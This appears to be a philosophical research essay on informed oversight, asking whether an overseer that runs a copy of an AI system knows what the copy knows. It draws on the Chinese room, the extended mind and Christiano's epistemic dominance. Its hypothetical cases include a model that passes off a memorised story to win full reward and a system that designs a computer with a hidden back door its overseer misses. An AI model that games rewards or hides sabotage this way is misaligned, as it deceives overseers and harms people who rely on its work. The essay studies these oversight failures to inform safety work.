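| a, b | Y | Score | Sign the reader needs |
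|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | w₀ | negative |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₀ + w₂ | positive |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₀ + w₁ | positive |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₀ + w₁ + w₂ | negative |

The first and last scores add up to 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂, and so do the middle two, so the scores in one pair can't both be negative while the scores in the other are both positive. Moving a score in the wrong direction also raises the penalty more than moving another score equally far in the right direction lowers it. The reader therefore does best by setting all its weights to zero and always predicting fifty-fifty. Its average penalty is then 1 bit, the same as if it hadn't seen the coins, so the usable information is 0.

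The coins can be of some help to the reader even when they give it zero usable bits. With weights of −1, 2 and 2, the reader favours the right answer in three of the four cases, with 73 per cent confidence each time. In the fourth case it is 95 per cent sure of the wrong answer, which brings its average penalty to about 1.44 bits. If only right and wrong answers were counted, this reader would do better than guessing, so the figure of zero depends on the penalty as well as on the reader.

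Suppose a process computes Y and stores it in a cell. The logistic reader can put a large weight on that cell and ignore the coins, which brings its penalty arbitrarily close to zero. It now has 1 usable bit. The computation has created usable information without changing the coins or the reader. The data processing inequality rules this out for Shannon information. Decryption also creates usable information, on a larger scale. For a reader that can only process ordinary language, an encrypted message has almost no usable information about its subject, while the decrypted message has plenty.

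Running a copy can therefore give an overseer new information, because it fills cells that were empty before. But the definition uses the best rule in V and ignores the work of finding it, so only a reader that already knows where to look can use the 1 bit. Suppose there are a million cells, each equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and only one is related to Y. Given thirty runs labeled with the correct value of Y, a reader can look for the cell that matches every time, and the chance that at least one wrong cell also matches is about one in a thousand. Without those labels, the reader can't tell which cell represents Y, however many runs it watches.

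Xu and colleagues show how to estimate usable information from samples, with a guaranteed limit on the error, but their samples also come labelled with the value of Y. In the coin example anyone can work out Y, but to find the value that means "memorised", the overseer would need stories whose origins it already knows. It would then have to hope that the same value works for books it has never heard of.

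How the process stores its answer also matters. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that information in a highly nonlinear form can be present in full and still be largely unusable. Suppose the process flips a third coin, stores the result r in one cell, and stores the exclusive-or of r and Y in another. Each cell is now equally likely to hold 0 or 1 whatever Y is, and the logistic reader again gets 0 usable bits. A reader that can also multiply the two cells together gets the whole bit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative", so a claim that the copy contains the answer needs to specify which reader can use it.

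Usable information can even be negative in a single case, meaning the reader would have predicted better without the input. This could happen with a stolen story that has had every sentence rewritten. If the copy's "memorised" value responds only to exact wording, it will be 0 for this story, and an overseer that trusts the value will be more confident that the story is original than if it had not checked the value.

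### When a part has what the whole lacks

Onofri (2025), in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, explains access to information using a machine described by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. The machine receives two whole numbers. Component A works out whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Together their outputs determine whether the sum is odd or even, but nothing the machine does depends on the sum. Stalnaker then adds component C, an exclusive-or gate connected to A and B, so that the machine's output depends on whether the sum is odd. Onofri defines a system as having access to information, in a given condition and for the purpose of a given behaviour, if it is disposed to make that behaviour depend on the information.

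Component A has access to whether the first number is even, but the complete machine doesn't. The machine's only behaviour is the gate's output, which is the same for two even numbers as for two odd ones. This is a counterexample to premise 3 of the tempting argument, that the whole has whatever a part has, at least if "has" means "has access to". We could run a wire from A to the outside and count its signal as part of the machine's behaviour, but that would be a different machine. Similarly, if the overseer's only relevant output is a reward that doesn't depend on the copy's "memorised" value, then the overseer has no access to that value when judging stories.

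Onofri's definition mentions a purpose because information can be available for one purpose and not for another. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, illustrate this with the reverse phone books that hackers prized in the early 1980s. A reverse phone book has the same entries as an ordinary one, sorted by number. With only the ordinary book, a hacker might have to read hundreds of pages to find out who has a certain number. People's memories can work the same way. Jack can't name the person in apartment 23-H, but when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H.

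Elga and Rayo describe such a person with an "access table", which lists the information available to them in each kind of situation. An access table for the overseer with the stolen story might look like this:

| What the overseer has to do | Information it can use |
|---|---|
| Predict what the model will write for a request | The exact text |
| Report one of the numbers in the trace | The exact number |
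| Set a reward that depends on whether the story is copied | Nothing relevant |

Elga and Rayo think we should ascribe a belief when the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief. They consider, but don't endorse, a rule that would ascribe the belief if the information appears in any row. An overseer that believed the story was stolen would presumably not give it full marks.

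Elga and Rayo (2021) trace these failures to fragmentation, meaning that a mind holds several bodies of information and uses different ones in different situations. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, they use this idea to build a theory of rational decisions in which "obvious" logical facts become available as the agent's attention moves.

Onofri repeats an objection that Bjerring and Tang made to fragmentation. Suppose an agent can see that statement s₁ entails s₂, and that s₂ entails s₃. If the agent has both facts available at once, and its beliefs in that situation are coherent, it must also see that s₁ entails s₃. People often miss this. Onofri describes a machine that misses it because it has enough time to complete either step, but not both in a row. Schwarz similarly objects that people manage to combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight.

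An overseer could fail in either way, and each failure would need a different repair. If it already has a reliable "memorised" value but doesn't use it when setting rewards, someone only has to connect that value to the reward-setting process. If it would have to combine thousands of values to reach the same conclusion, it needs more computing time or a better method.

### States that lead to beliefs without being beliefs

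Human minds also contain information that their owners can't use freely. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives the example of a speaker who can tell at once that a sentence is grammatical but can't say why. The speaker's judgement probably depends on psychological states that store the grammar of the language. Stich calls these states subdoxastic, meaning that they help to cause beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. Depth perception depends on them too. In experiments by Béla Julesz, people looked at two copies of a random pattern of dots, one with each eye. When a section of one copy was shifted slightly, they saw that section in front of the rest or behind it, but they couldn't report the shift that caused this.

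Stich was arguing against Gilbert Harman, who denied any distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states. Stich thought beliefs have two features that subdoxastic states lack. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them, and beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", which means that almost any belief can combine with others to produce new ones. For example, a linguist whose own speech follows some rule of grammar may believe that if English has this rule, her rival's theory is wrong. She may still not conclude that her rival is wrong, because the rule in her head doesn't combine with her beliefs about linguistics.

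The "memorised" value in the copy is cut off from the overseer in the same way. The overseer may believe that stolen stories deserve −10, but the value doesn't combine with this belief to produce a low mark. It is even more isolated than a rule of grammar, which affects what the speaker believes about sentences. The copy's value may affect nothing outside the copy except the story's wording.

Stich's hardest case comes from experiments by E. H. Hess, who showed men two photographs of the same girl, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but generally couldn't identify any difference between the two. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked, but Stich thinks the question would then have led them to form a new belief rather than reminded them of an existing one. Likewise, if an overseer finds evidence of plagiarism by searching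 the trace after someone asks about it, this doesn't show that it knew before. Schwarz might say that it had known all along. The disagreement may be partly about words, since on either view the overseer had given the story full marks before the question.

### Simulative reasoning and blind emulation

Sometimes a reasoner does get usable conclusions by imitating another. Barnden, in *Simulative Reasoning, Commonsense Psychology and Artificial Intelligence*, describes an AI system that has to work out what a man called Xavier thinks. The system's store of facts includes three about Xavier's beliefs:

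- Xavier believes that Mike is tall.
- Xavier believes that if Mike is tall, then Sue is short.
- Xavier believes that if Sue is short, then Sue is clever.

The system opens a temporary workspace, removes the label "Xavier believes that" from each line, and reasons with the remaining statements as if they were its own beliefs. It concludes that Sue is short and then that she is clever. When it leaves the workspace, it restores the label and stores "Xavier believes that Sue is clever". Researchers liked this method because it takes less computation than methods that carry the label through every step. Between removing and restoring the label, the system does only the work it would do to reach the conclusion for itself.

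The label keeps the system from adopting Xavier's opinions. The conclusion is also provisional, since Xavier may never have put these thoughts together. In Barnden's approach, the system should hesitate to credit Xavier with the conclusion if someone says that he hadn't "brought the ideas together in his mind".

An overseer that runs a copy of a neural network also imitates another reasoner, but without representing that reasoner's beliefs as sentences. Barnden's system starts with sentences in its own language, already labelled as Xavier's beliefs, and applies its own rules of inference to them. The overseer starts with weights and a request, and multiplies numbers. When the run ends, it can truthfully record "the copy would write this story". But its workspace contains no line that reads "this story comes from that book", so it has no such belief to label and extract.

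Suppose an extractor, a procedure that puts what a machine knows into explicit form, found the "memorised" value and translated it. The overseer could then store "the copy believes that this story is memorised". To use this in setting a reward, the overseer would still have to decide whether to remove the label "the copy believes that" and treat the story as memorised. The copy may be wrong about the story, just as Xavier may be wrong about Sue. For instance, it might mistake a common fairy-tale opening for a passage from a particular book. An overseer that always removed the label would then mark down an original story for plagiarism.

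## What does the Chinese room show about a reasoner that runs another mind?

An overseer might not know what its copy knows because the copy runs in a part of the machine that the overseer never inspects. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined a case where this explanation doesn't apply, because he carries out another mind's program himself, one step at a time. He argued that he still wouldn't understand what the program seems to understand.

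### The man in the room

Searle argued against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories using stored facts about things such as restaurants. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If you ask readers whether he ate it, they will say no, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could answer questions like this too.

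Searle asks us to imagine him locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. With good enough rules and enough practice, he gives answers that nobody outside can tell from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English equally well, but he knows what those stories are about. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running the program doesn't make a computer understand Chinese either.

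Alan Turing had described a similar arrangement in 1948, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts. His "paper machine" was a chess program written out in ordinary language for a person to follow. The person could produce the moves of a winning game without knowing how to play chess, that strings like "N-KB3" are chess moves, or even that a game was being played.

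### Memorising the rules

According to the systems reply, the whole system understands the story even though the man doesn't. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols.

Searle answered by having the man memorize the rules and symbols and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, "because the system is just a part of him".

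The Chinese room is the closest that the philosophical literature comes to an overseer running a copy of an AI system, and one variation is especially close. Some critics proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man running this program by turning valves on a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He added that the man could instead do all the firings in his imagination. Running a neural network also consists of many small steps, so in principle a person could do that in his head too.

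Suppose the overseer of the story-writing model is a man who learns the weights by heart and calculates the story himself, which would take him far longer than a lifetime. Unlike the man in the Chinese room, he can read what he produces, because the story is in English. He also knows every number in the trace, because he worked each one out. He knows that value number 4,118 is 1, but not that a 1 in that position means "memorised", so he admires the story and gives it full marks.

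Searle was trying to show that nothing in the room understands Chinese. In informed oversight, we assume instead that the copy does know where the story came from, and ask whether the overseer running it knows too. The thought experiment is relevant to that question even if we reject Searle's conclusion, because we only need his claim that the man doesn't understand Chinese, which supporters of the systems reply also accept.

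Even if Searle were right about the rest, it wouldn't help the overseer much. He grants that a program could answer as well as a native speaker without understanding anything. Likewise, the copy's "memorised" value could affect how the story is worded even if nothing in the copy understands what plagiarism is. The plagiarised story would still get full marks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes critics who dispute even the claim that the man doesn't understand Chinese. Some say he might understand it despite his denials, and others say the answer depends on what we mean by "understand". This dispute matters less for oversight, because if the man can't say that the story is stolen and doesn't mark it down, any understanding he has doesn't help the people relying on his marks.

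### Copeland's logical reply

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland thinks Searle's argument fails whether or not computers can understand anything. In the original version, Searle concludes that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese from the premise that the man inside it doesn't. Copeland compares this to arguing that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because Bill, who cleans its offices, has never sold any there.

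Copeland claims only that we can't tell whether the system understands Chinese by asking Joe. He agrees with Searle that the systems reply begs the question, and he thinks that Schank's program didn't understand its stories.

When Joe memorises the rules, the system becomes a part of him, and this allows Searle to make a better argument. Copeland reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Joe doesn't understand Chinese.
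2. The system is a part of Joe.
3. If Joe can't do something, no part of Joe can do it.
4. So the system doesn't understand Chinese.

This version is valid, but Copeland points out that Searle gives no reason to believe step 3. In Copeland's counterexample, AI researchers kidnap a man and install a program on a small area of his cortex. The brain has so much spare capacity that his own faculties are unaffected. The program proves theorems of tense logic, a branch of logic that deals with time. Wires connect his head to a keyboard and a screen, and he watches the formulas go in and the proofs come out without understanding any of them. Part of him can therefore prove theorems that he can't prove himself.

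Searle might reply that the man can prove theorems, since a part of him now does. But the man says he can't. Copeland argues that if we ignore him, we should also ignore Joe when he says that he doesn't understand Chinese, and then Searle loses his first premise. Searle might instead say that step 3 is false in general but true of understanding. Copeland doesn't find this promising, because he can tell the same kind of story about any mental ability. If the researchers could make the man's liver work like a brain and connect it to the outside world, the liver might understand many things that the man doesn't.

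The argument that an overseer knows whatever its simulated copy knows relies on the principle "if any part of Joe can do it, Joe can". This reverses the direction of "if Joe can't do it, no part of Joe can", but the two are logically equivalent, because each rules out exactly the case in which a part of Joe can do something that Joe can't. The man on the couch is such a case, so he is a counterexample to both.

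The dispute becomes clearer if we write down three claims that can't all be true:

- The copy knows that the story is stolen.
- The overseer, which contains the copy, doesn't know that the story is stolen.
- Whatever a part knows, the whole knows.

The tempting argument and Searle's both assume that the overseer knows whatever a part of it knows. In the tempting argument, the copy knows about the theft, so the overseer must know too. Searle would accept that the overseer doesn't know, and would then have to deny that the copy knows anything. Copeland rejects the shared assumption, and without it the copy can know about the theft while the overseer doesn't.

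A whole often does know what one of its parts knows. Copeland quotes Searle as saying that his brain understands English, and Searle understands English too. Whether the whole knows seems to depend on where the part's output goes. In Copeland's example, the proofs go straight from the cortex to the screen, without passing through anything the man uses to think or speak.

The whole can also use a part's output without understanding it. In a later paper, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland says that modules in our brains solve tensor equations (a fairly advanced kind of mathematics) so that we can catch cricket balls. A fielder who has never heard of tensors still gets to the ball, because the solution reaches his arms and legs. If the copy's "memorised" value reached the reward in this way, the overseer might mark down stolen stories without being able to say why.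 It would fail Christiano's test, which is based on an overseer's stated answers, but it would stop rewarding theft.

### Two minds in one body

Even if the man who memorises the rules doesn't understand Chinese, another mind might. According to the virtual mind reply, running the program creates a new mind, distinct from both the man and the system as a whole. Similarly, when a games console runs a clever character and a stupid one at once, we don't conclude that the console is both clever and stupid.

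The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version from the philosopher David Cole, who asked what a real conversation with the room would be like. People outside might ask in Chinese "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" or "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle's height, breakfast or politics. If anyone understands the questions, it must be someone with a different life and different opinions. Cole also imagined one program that answers questions in Chinese and Korean, with different memories and beliefs in each language. Each answerer denies knowing the other's language. The system can't be identical with both of them, so he concluded it isn't identical with either.

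Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, applies this idea to the man who has memorised everything. Block says the memorised version still has the components that we would see alongside the central processor in a computer, even though we see only the man. If the program moves a number from one register to another, the man has to copy it from one imagined piece of scratch paper to another. He is an English-speaking system that runs a Chinese-speaking system, and his body contains both.

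To show how separate the man is from the Chinese speaker he simulates, Block imagines that the man runs the program as a nine-to-five job. During working hours, he says only what the program tells him to say. If someone speaks to him in English, he may reply with a badly pronounced "No speak English", a phrase the simulated speaker once memorized. After five o'clock, he responds to Chinese like anyone else who doesn't know the language.

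The man has more power than the Chinese speaker he simulates. If the man quits to become a magician, the Chinese speaker disappears. The Chinese speaker can also plan to become a magician, but his planning pauses when the man leaves work at five o'clock and resumes only when the man returns. If the Chinese speaker set off for the airport to fly to China, the man could stop him by no longer following the program.

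An overseer has the same sort of power over its copy. It can start, pause, or delete the copy, and the copy can do nothing that the overseer doesn't compute. But this control doesn't guarantee that the overseer knows what is in the copy's mind. Block's employee has complete control over the Chinese speaker's existence, yet has no idea that the Chinese speaker wants to be a magician. The employee would find out about the trip to China only when he noticed himself heading for the airport.

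### Searle's answer

Searle had anticipated the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that they are "not even remotely alike". The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, he said, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". In his view the Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English one that shuffles meaningless symbols according to rules written in English. The only reason to think it understands Chinese is that it can fool Chinese speakers, and he had designed the example to show that this isn't enough.

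This answer describes the Chinese symbols as they look to the man. Everyone agrees that they are squiggles to him. The dispute is over whether they are squiggles to the other subsystem. Block similarly objects that Searle in effect concludes there are no Chinese thoughts because the man is unaware of any. He notes that people with multiple personalities often have one personality that is unaware of the others.

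I think Searle has a stronger objection in the stomach.

Searle pointed out that a stomach also has input, processing and output, and that at some level of description it runs any number of programs. He saw no principled way to deny that stomachs understand if input, output and a program in between are enough for understanding. The two cases can't be separated by saying that the room takes in information and the stomach takes in food, because the Chinese symbols carry no information for the man, and an outsider could treat food as information too.

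One possible reply is that the outsider would have to invent a code to turn digestion into sensible conversation, and the code would then be what made the conversation sensible. This reply applies Christiano's rule that an ascription procedure must not do the difficult reasoning itself. Chinese speakers need no such code to read the room's answers. But the reply only distinguishes the room from the stomach, and Searle could still say that the room's answers have meaning only for the people who read them.

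The physicist Roger Penrose had a different objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He found it very implausible that a person's calculations could produce a disembodied understanding that had no effect on the person's own consciousness. Block himself doubts that the Chinese system has any experiences, since consciousness may depend on how a program is physically carried out. Searle has argued elsewhere that nothing can have thoughts about the world without being conscious, so for him this doubt would be decisive. The doubt matters little to an overseer, which needs to find out whether the story came from a book and can leave open whether the copy has any experiences.

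### The case for saying that the whole system knows

Even if there are two minds in one body, someone may still want to say that the whole system knows whatever either of them knows. Dennett defended the systems reply against Searle in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that the claim is that the larger system has new powers itself, and that nobody claims it gives them to the smaller system inside it. On this view, the man gains no understanding of Chinese from being part of a system that understands it.

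A better case for the overseer comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which argues that a person's beliefs can be partly outside the person's head. The paper compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too.

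We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same about Otto before he opened the notebook. Saying that he believed only that the address was in the notebook would add a step to every explanation of what he does, which they consider as pointless as explaining Inga's actions by her beliefs about her own memory. They also describe a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but has written down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and only the notebook explains the difference.

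Clark and Chalmers suggest that other people, like the notebook, might hold some of a person's beliefs. One partner in an unusually interdependent couple might hold some of the other's, and a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. They say the most important factor is "a high degree of trust, reliance, and accessibility". If a waiter can hold a customer's beliefs, it seems that a copy of a language model could in principle hold an overseer's.

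This is probably the best argument that the overseer knows, and it doesn't depend on the copy being inside the overseer. Clark and Chalmers hold that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, wherever it is stored. The information in Otto's notebook can therefore be among his beliefs, but the same reasoning implies that information in a copy isn't the overseer's belief merely because the overseer contains the copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's man does the reverse of what Otto does, by memorizing the notebooks. On Clark and Chalmers's view, memorizing them shouldn't by itself change what he believes.

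### Would the copy pass Otto's test?

Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's notebook that make it reasonable to call its contents his beliefs. When the notebook would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it. He can get the information without difficulty. He automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, which is why it is there. They aren't sure that a belief must have been consciously accepted, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing, but they say the other three features are crucial.

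The copy works very well for predicting what the system will write, because the overseer can run it whenever the question comes up and can safely accept the result. If we count the copy as part of the overseer, we could reasonably say that the overseer has this information even before the run, much as Otto has the address before he looks it up. Clark and Chalmers allow for this kind of limited success, since they say people may meet the conditions in some areas and not in others.

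When the question is whether the story is stolen, the copy may fail every condition. The overseer can consult the copy before each reward, but gets only the same story again and a trace it can't read. Similarly, Otto couldn't use a notebook in a language he couldn't read to find the museum, even if he carried it everywhere and learned to copy out its pages perfectly.

Clark and Chalmers consider how hard a belief can be to retrieve. In their example, Inga's friend Lucy has a memory that is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. They say she believes that the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can retrieve the address. They would be more reluctant to say so if she struggled to retrieve it, with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist's help. An overseer that needs years of research to find the right value has much worse access than Lucy. Clark and Chalmers also say that if someone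 often answers "I don't know" without checking their notes, the notes count less clearly as part of what they believe. An overseer that can't tell whether a story is copied will always answer "I don't know."

Automatic trust raises a different problem. Otto accepts whatever he reads in his notebook, which is reasonable because he wrote it himself. The overseer's job is to judge the system, so it has good reason not to trust a copy of that system automatically. Suppose it does so anyway, and the copy says that the story is original. The overseer then meets the condition of automatic trust but ends up with a false belief. Clark and Chalmers are writing about belief, which can be false, but the tempting argument concludes that the overseer *knows* about the theft.

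The past-acceptance condition fails for a simpler reason. Otto chose his notebook's entries, but training put the contents into the copy's weights, and the overseer may never have read any of them. Clark and Chalmers might not insist on this condition. They ask whether Otto would believe a new entry if someone had tampered with his notebook, and don't think such cases have categorical answers.

Twin Otto suggests a more direct test. He and Otto walk to different streets because their notebooks contain different addresses. The test compares two overseers that are identical except for the copies of the AI system they run. Both copies write the same brilliant story, one from memory and the other by an extraordinary coincidence, so the "memorised" value is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If the overseers used this value as Otto uses his notebook, their rewards would be close to −10 and 10,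 using the invented scores from the plagiarism example. But an overseer that can't tell memorised stories from original ones gives the story 9.8 in both cases.

### Which part gives the verdict

The systems reply makes it defensible to say that the whole assembly knows about the theft, but that may not help the part that sets the reward. In Anatoly Mickevich's 1961 Russian short story "The Game", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Perhaps the stadium as a whole understood the sentence, but a student marking the translation would have needed somebody to show it to him.

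Information can fail to pass in either direction between Block's employee and the program he runs. At eleven in the morning, he understands English, but if a visitor asks him in English whether he has seen her umbrella, the program makes him say "No speak English", even if he has seen it. At six in the evening, he can tell her about the umbrella but can't help a visitor who asks in Chinese. Both speakers share the same body all day, and what a visitor can find out depends on which of them answers. When the overseer sets a reward, the judging part always answers, so the fact that the story is stolen has to reach that part before it sets the reward.

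## What would an overseer need beyond running the copy?

In 2019 Christiano proposed a test of whether an overseer knows what the system it oversees knows. We ask the overseer what it believes, use some reasonable procedure to work out what the system believes, and imagine an observer who learns about both sets of beliefs and decides which to trust. The overseer doesn't have to follow every step of the system's computation, or even agree with its conclusions.

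### Epistemic dominance

Christiano rejected the test that the better-informed party is the one whose beliefs are closer to the truth on every question, because nobody could pass it. Even learning a true fact can make some beliefs less accurate. Someone who learns that a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time will expect heads on the next toss, and on one toss in ten their belief would have been closer to the truth if they hadn't known.

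*Towards formalizing universality* therefore uses the observer's trust instead. The overseer's beliefs epistemically dominate the system's, from the observer's viewpoint, if this holds for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ:

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

- X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and its expected value is the probability of yes.
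- E₁ is the overseer's set of beliefs, so E₁[X] is the value the overseer expects X to have.
- E₂ is the set of beliefs that we ascribe to the system.
- Φ(E₁, E₂) is a piece of information about both sets, such as "the overseer puts X near 0.25 and the system puts it above 0.9".
- E is the observer's own expectation, and the upright bar means "given that".

The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ, and the right side is the observer's estimate of the overseer's answer after learning Φ. If the two are always equal, an observer who knows the overseer's beliefs gains nothing by also learning the system's. For example, if the overseer's answer is 0.25 and the system's is 0.9, an observer who learns both settles on 0.25.

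Christiano uses "nice" to mean roughly that Φ is simple to define and "open" in a technical sense. If we think of each set of beliefs as an infinite table of numbers, an open property is one that we can confirm by reading finitely many entries to a finite precision. "The system puts X above 0.9" is open, but "the system puts X at exactly 0.9" isn't, because no finite number of decimal places would confirm it. Christiano added the condition because of quantities that depend on the overseer's own answers. For example, let X be 1 if the overseer puts X below one half, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who hears the overseer's estimate can work out the true value of X, which always differs from the estimate. Christiano called such cases tricky and suggested openness as the minimum condition that might prevent paradoxes, though he wasn't sure the definition was exactly right.

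### A computer with a hidden flaw

One of Christiano's examples is a system that designs a computer with a back door, which an attacker can use to take the computer over. Suppose the overseer has a copy of the system and runs it. It gets the same design, down to the last transistor, and sees nothing wrong. Let X be 1 if the flaw works and 0 if it doesn't. With invented numbers, the test might go like this:

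| Whose belief | Probability that the flaw works |
|---|---|
| The overseer's, when we ask it | 0.01 |
| The copy's, by a reasonable ascription | 0.99 |
| The observer's, after learning both | 0.95 |

The left side of the equation is 0.95 and the right side is 0.01. The equation has to hold for every X and every Φ, so this one failure means the overseer doesn't dominate the copy.

The observer's 0.95 depends on how much they trust the copy. If they also started at 0.01, they must think the copy is about 1,900 times as likely to have such a strong belief when the flaw works as when it doesn't. This is because their odds that the flaw works have to rise from 1:99 to 19:1, a factor of 19 × 99 = 1,881. That is a lot of trust, but perhaps not too much for a system that placed the flaw itself.

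Running the copy again changes none of these numbers. The overseer would pass this question if it examined the design, found the flaw and answered 0.95. It might also pass with a much lower answer. Suppose it finds the flaw but also knows that the computer will be in a locked room with no network connection, and answers 0.05. An observer who thinks the overseer has considered everything, including whatever made the copy so confident, will accept the 0.05.

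How the overseer arrives at its answer also matters. Suppose two overseers both output 0.95, one because it traced the circuit and the other because a programmer typed in 0.95 as a guess. An observer may trust only the first. In Christiano's definition, dominance depends on both the beliefs and how we describe the computations that produce them.

A dominant overseer can still make mistakes. Christiano accepted that a system will sometimes trick its overseer by luck, when it bets on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true. Dominance rules out an advantage that the observer could have expected. If the system is up to something and the overseer can't tell, then its being up to something should be no evidence that harm will follow, but in the table it is very strong evidence.

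Selection makes luck a bigger problem. If training generates a million designs and keeps the one the overseer rates highest, it may well keep one that fools the overseer. Christiano answered that the test should apply to the whole process, including the selection. He gave Hubinger much the same answer about lookup tables.

### Ascription universality

No single overseer can dominate every computation, since there is always a bigger computation with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, with one overseer A[C] for each computation C. We read the beliefs of A[C] off its answers. The family is *ascription universal* if A[C] dominates C for every C, whichever reasonable procedure we use to assign beliefs to C.

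The family has an idealised version and a practical one. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on the size of C, and its parts work perfectly. It could be a debate in which two flawless AI debaters argue before a human judge, with more rounds for larger computations. In the practical version, the parts are imperfect, but A[C] may use C itself as a hint. For example, the debaters might share weights and internal activity with the network they are discussing, or an HCH tree might have tools for interpreting the network's internal activity and relating it to the training data.

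These practical overseers have everything that an overseer with a copy has, and some have much more. Yet Christiano thought that none of the ones he listed was plausibly universal without further mechanisms. His view counts heavily against the argument that running a copy of a system is enough to know what it knows, because he hoped that overseers of this kind could be made to work.

An overseer has to account for even the parts of the copy that it can't follow. Christiano explains why, using a program that looks for a simple rule for labelling pictures, keeps one that does well on thousands of examples, and applies it to a new picture. We might ascribe to this program the belief that the picture contains a certain curve, one that often appears in pictures of dogs. Even if nobody understands why the rule works, its record is a good reason to think that the belief is true, so an observer would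 give it some weight and the overseer can't ignore it.

### From atoms to Alice and Bob

How hard this is depends on the form of the system's beliefs. In Christiano's easiest case, the system draws conclusions from statements such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The overseer can work out how well these statements explain the answers in the training data. If they explain the answers much better than the alternatives do, Bayes' theorem implies that they are probably true, and the overseer can then draw the same conclusions. This is what Barnden's program does with Xavier's beliefs, except that the overseer first checks whether the beliefs are likely to be true.

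The simulated room with Alice and Bob in it is much harder. The overseer can use the same method to check that the physics is reliable, and it can run the simulation to get the position of every atom a minute from now. But those positions don't answer the question of whether Alice is annoyed with Bob.

The overseer would also need a bridging hypothesis, which identifies familiar things in the simulation. For example, the hypothesis might be that a certain mass of atoms is Alice, that one kind of vibration in the air near the top of it is her voice, and that some pattern inside her head is annoyance. Christiano suggests searching through possible hypotheses and testing them in two ways. First, a good hypothesis should explain facts about people that the overseer already has. If the "annoyance" pattern tends to appear just before Alice raises her voice, that supports the hypothesis. Second,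 the simulation should obey rules that we know hold for people, even though nobody built those rules in. For instance, the atoms identified as Alice should never be on both sides of the room at once.

Christiano hopes that the bridge won't be much harder to find than the physics. He reasons that training kept this physics only because it helped to answer questions about people, so the program must already contain some of the connection between atoms and people. This seems right for the questions in the training data. A program that correctly predicted whether Alice would say yes must have had some way of getting from air vibrations to the word "yes". But it might not have had any way of getting from her brain to whether she meant it, which an overseer would usually care about more.

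Christiano's next example involves reasoning that no human would use. A program predicts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a square table of numbers. The overseer doesn't know that each row i represents an uncertain statement X(i), or that the entry in row i and column j represents the probability that X(i) and X(j) are both true. X(0) is "the market will rise", so the program outputs the entry in row 0, column 0. The program picks the table with the largest determinant, a single number computed from all the entries, among those that satisfy certain constraints. One constraint is that if X(i) and X(j) together imply X(k), the entry for i and j can't be larger than the entry for i and k. Probabilities satisfy this constraint because X(i) and X(k) are both true whenever X(i) and X(j) are.

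If the program has a good record, the overseer can easily learn to trust the entry for the market. The other entries may represent beliefs too. Row 17 might correspond to "the central bank will cut interest rates", and an observer who was told this would take its number seriously. To do the same, the overseer has to find out what row 17 stands for and whether to trust its number.

In this case there is a mathematical argument for why tables like this should tend to be accurate, but Christiano didn't think the overseer could rely on having it. Finding the argument is a separate problem from finding the program and might be much harder. He also doubted that every good method of reasoning has such an argument.

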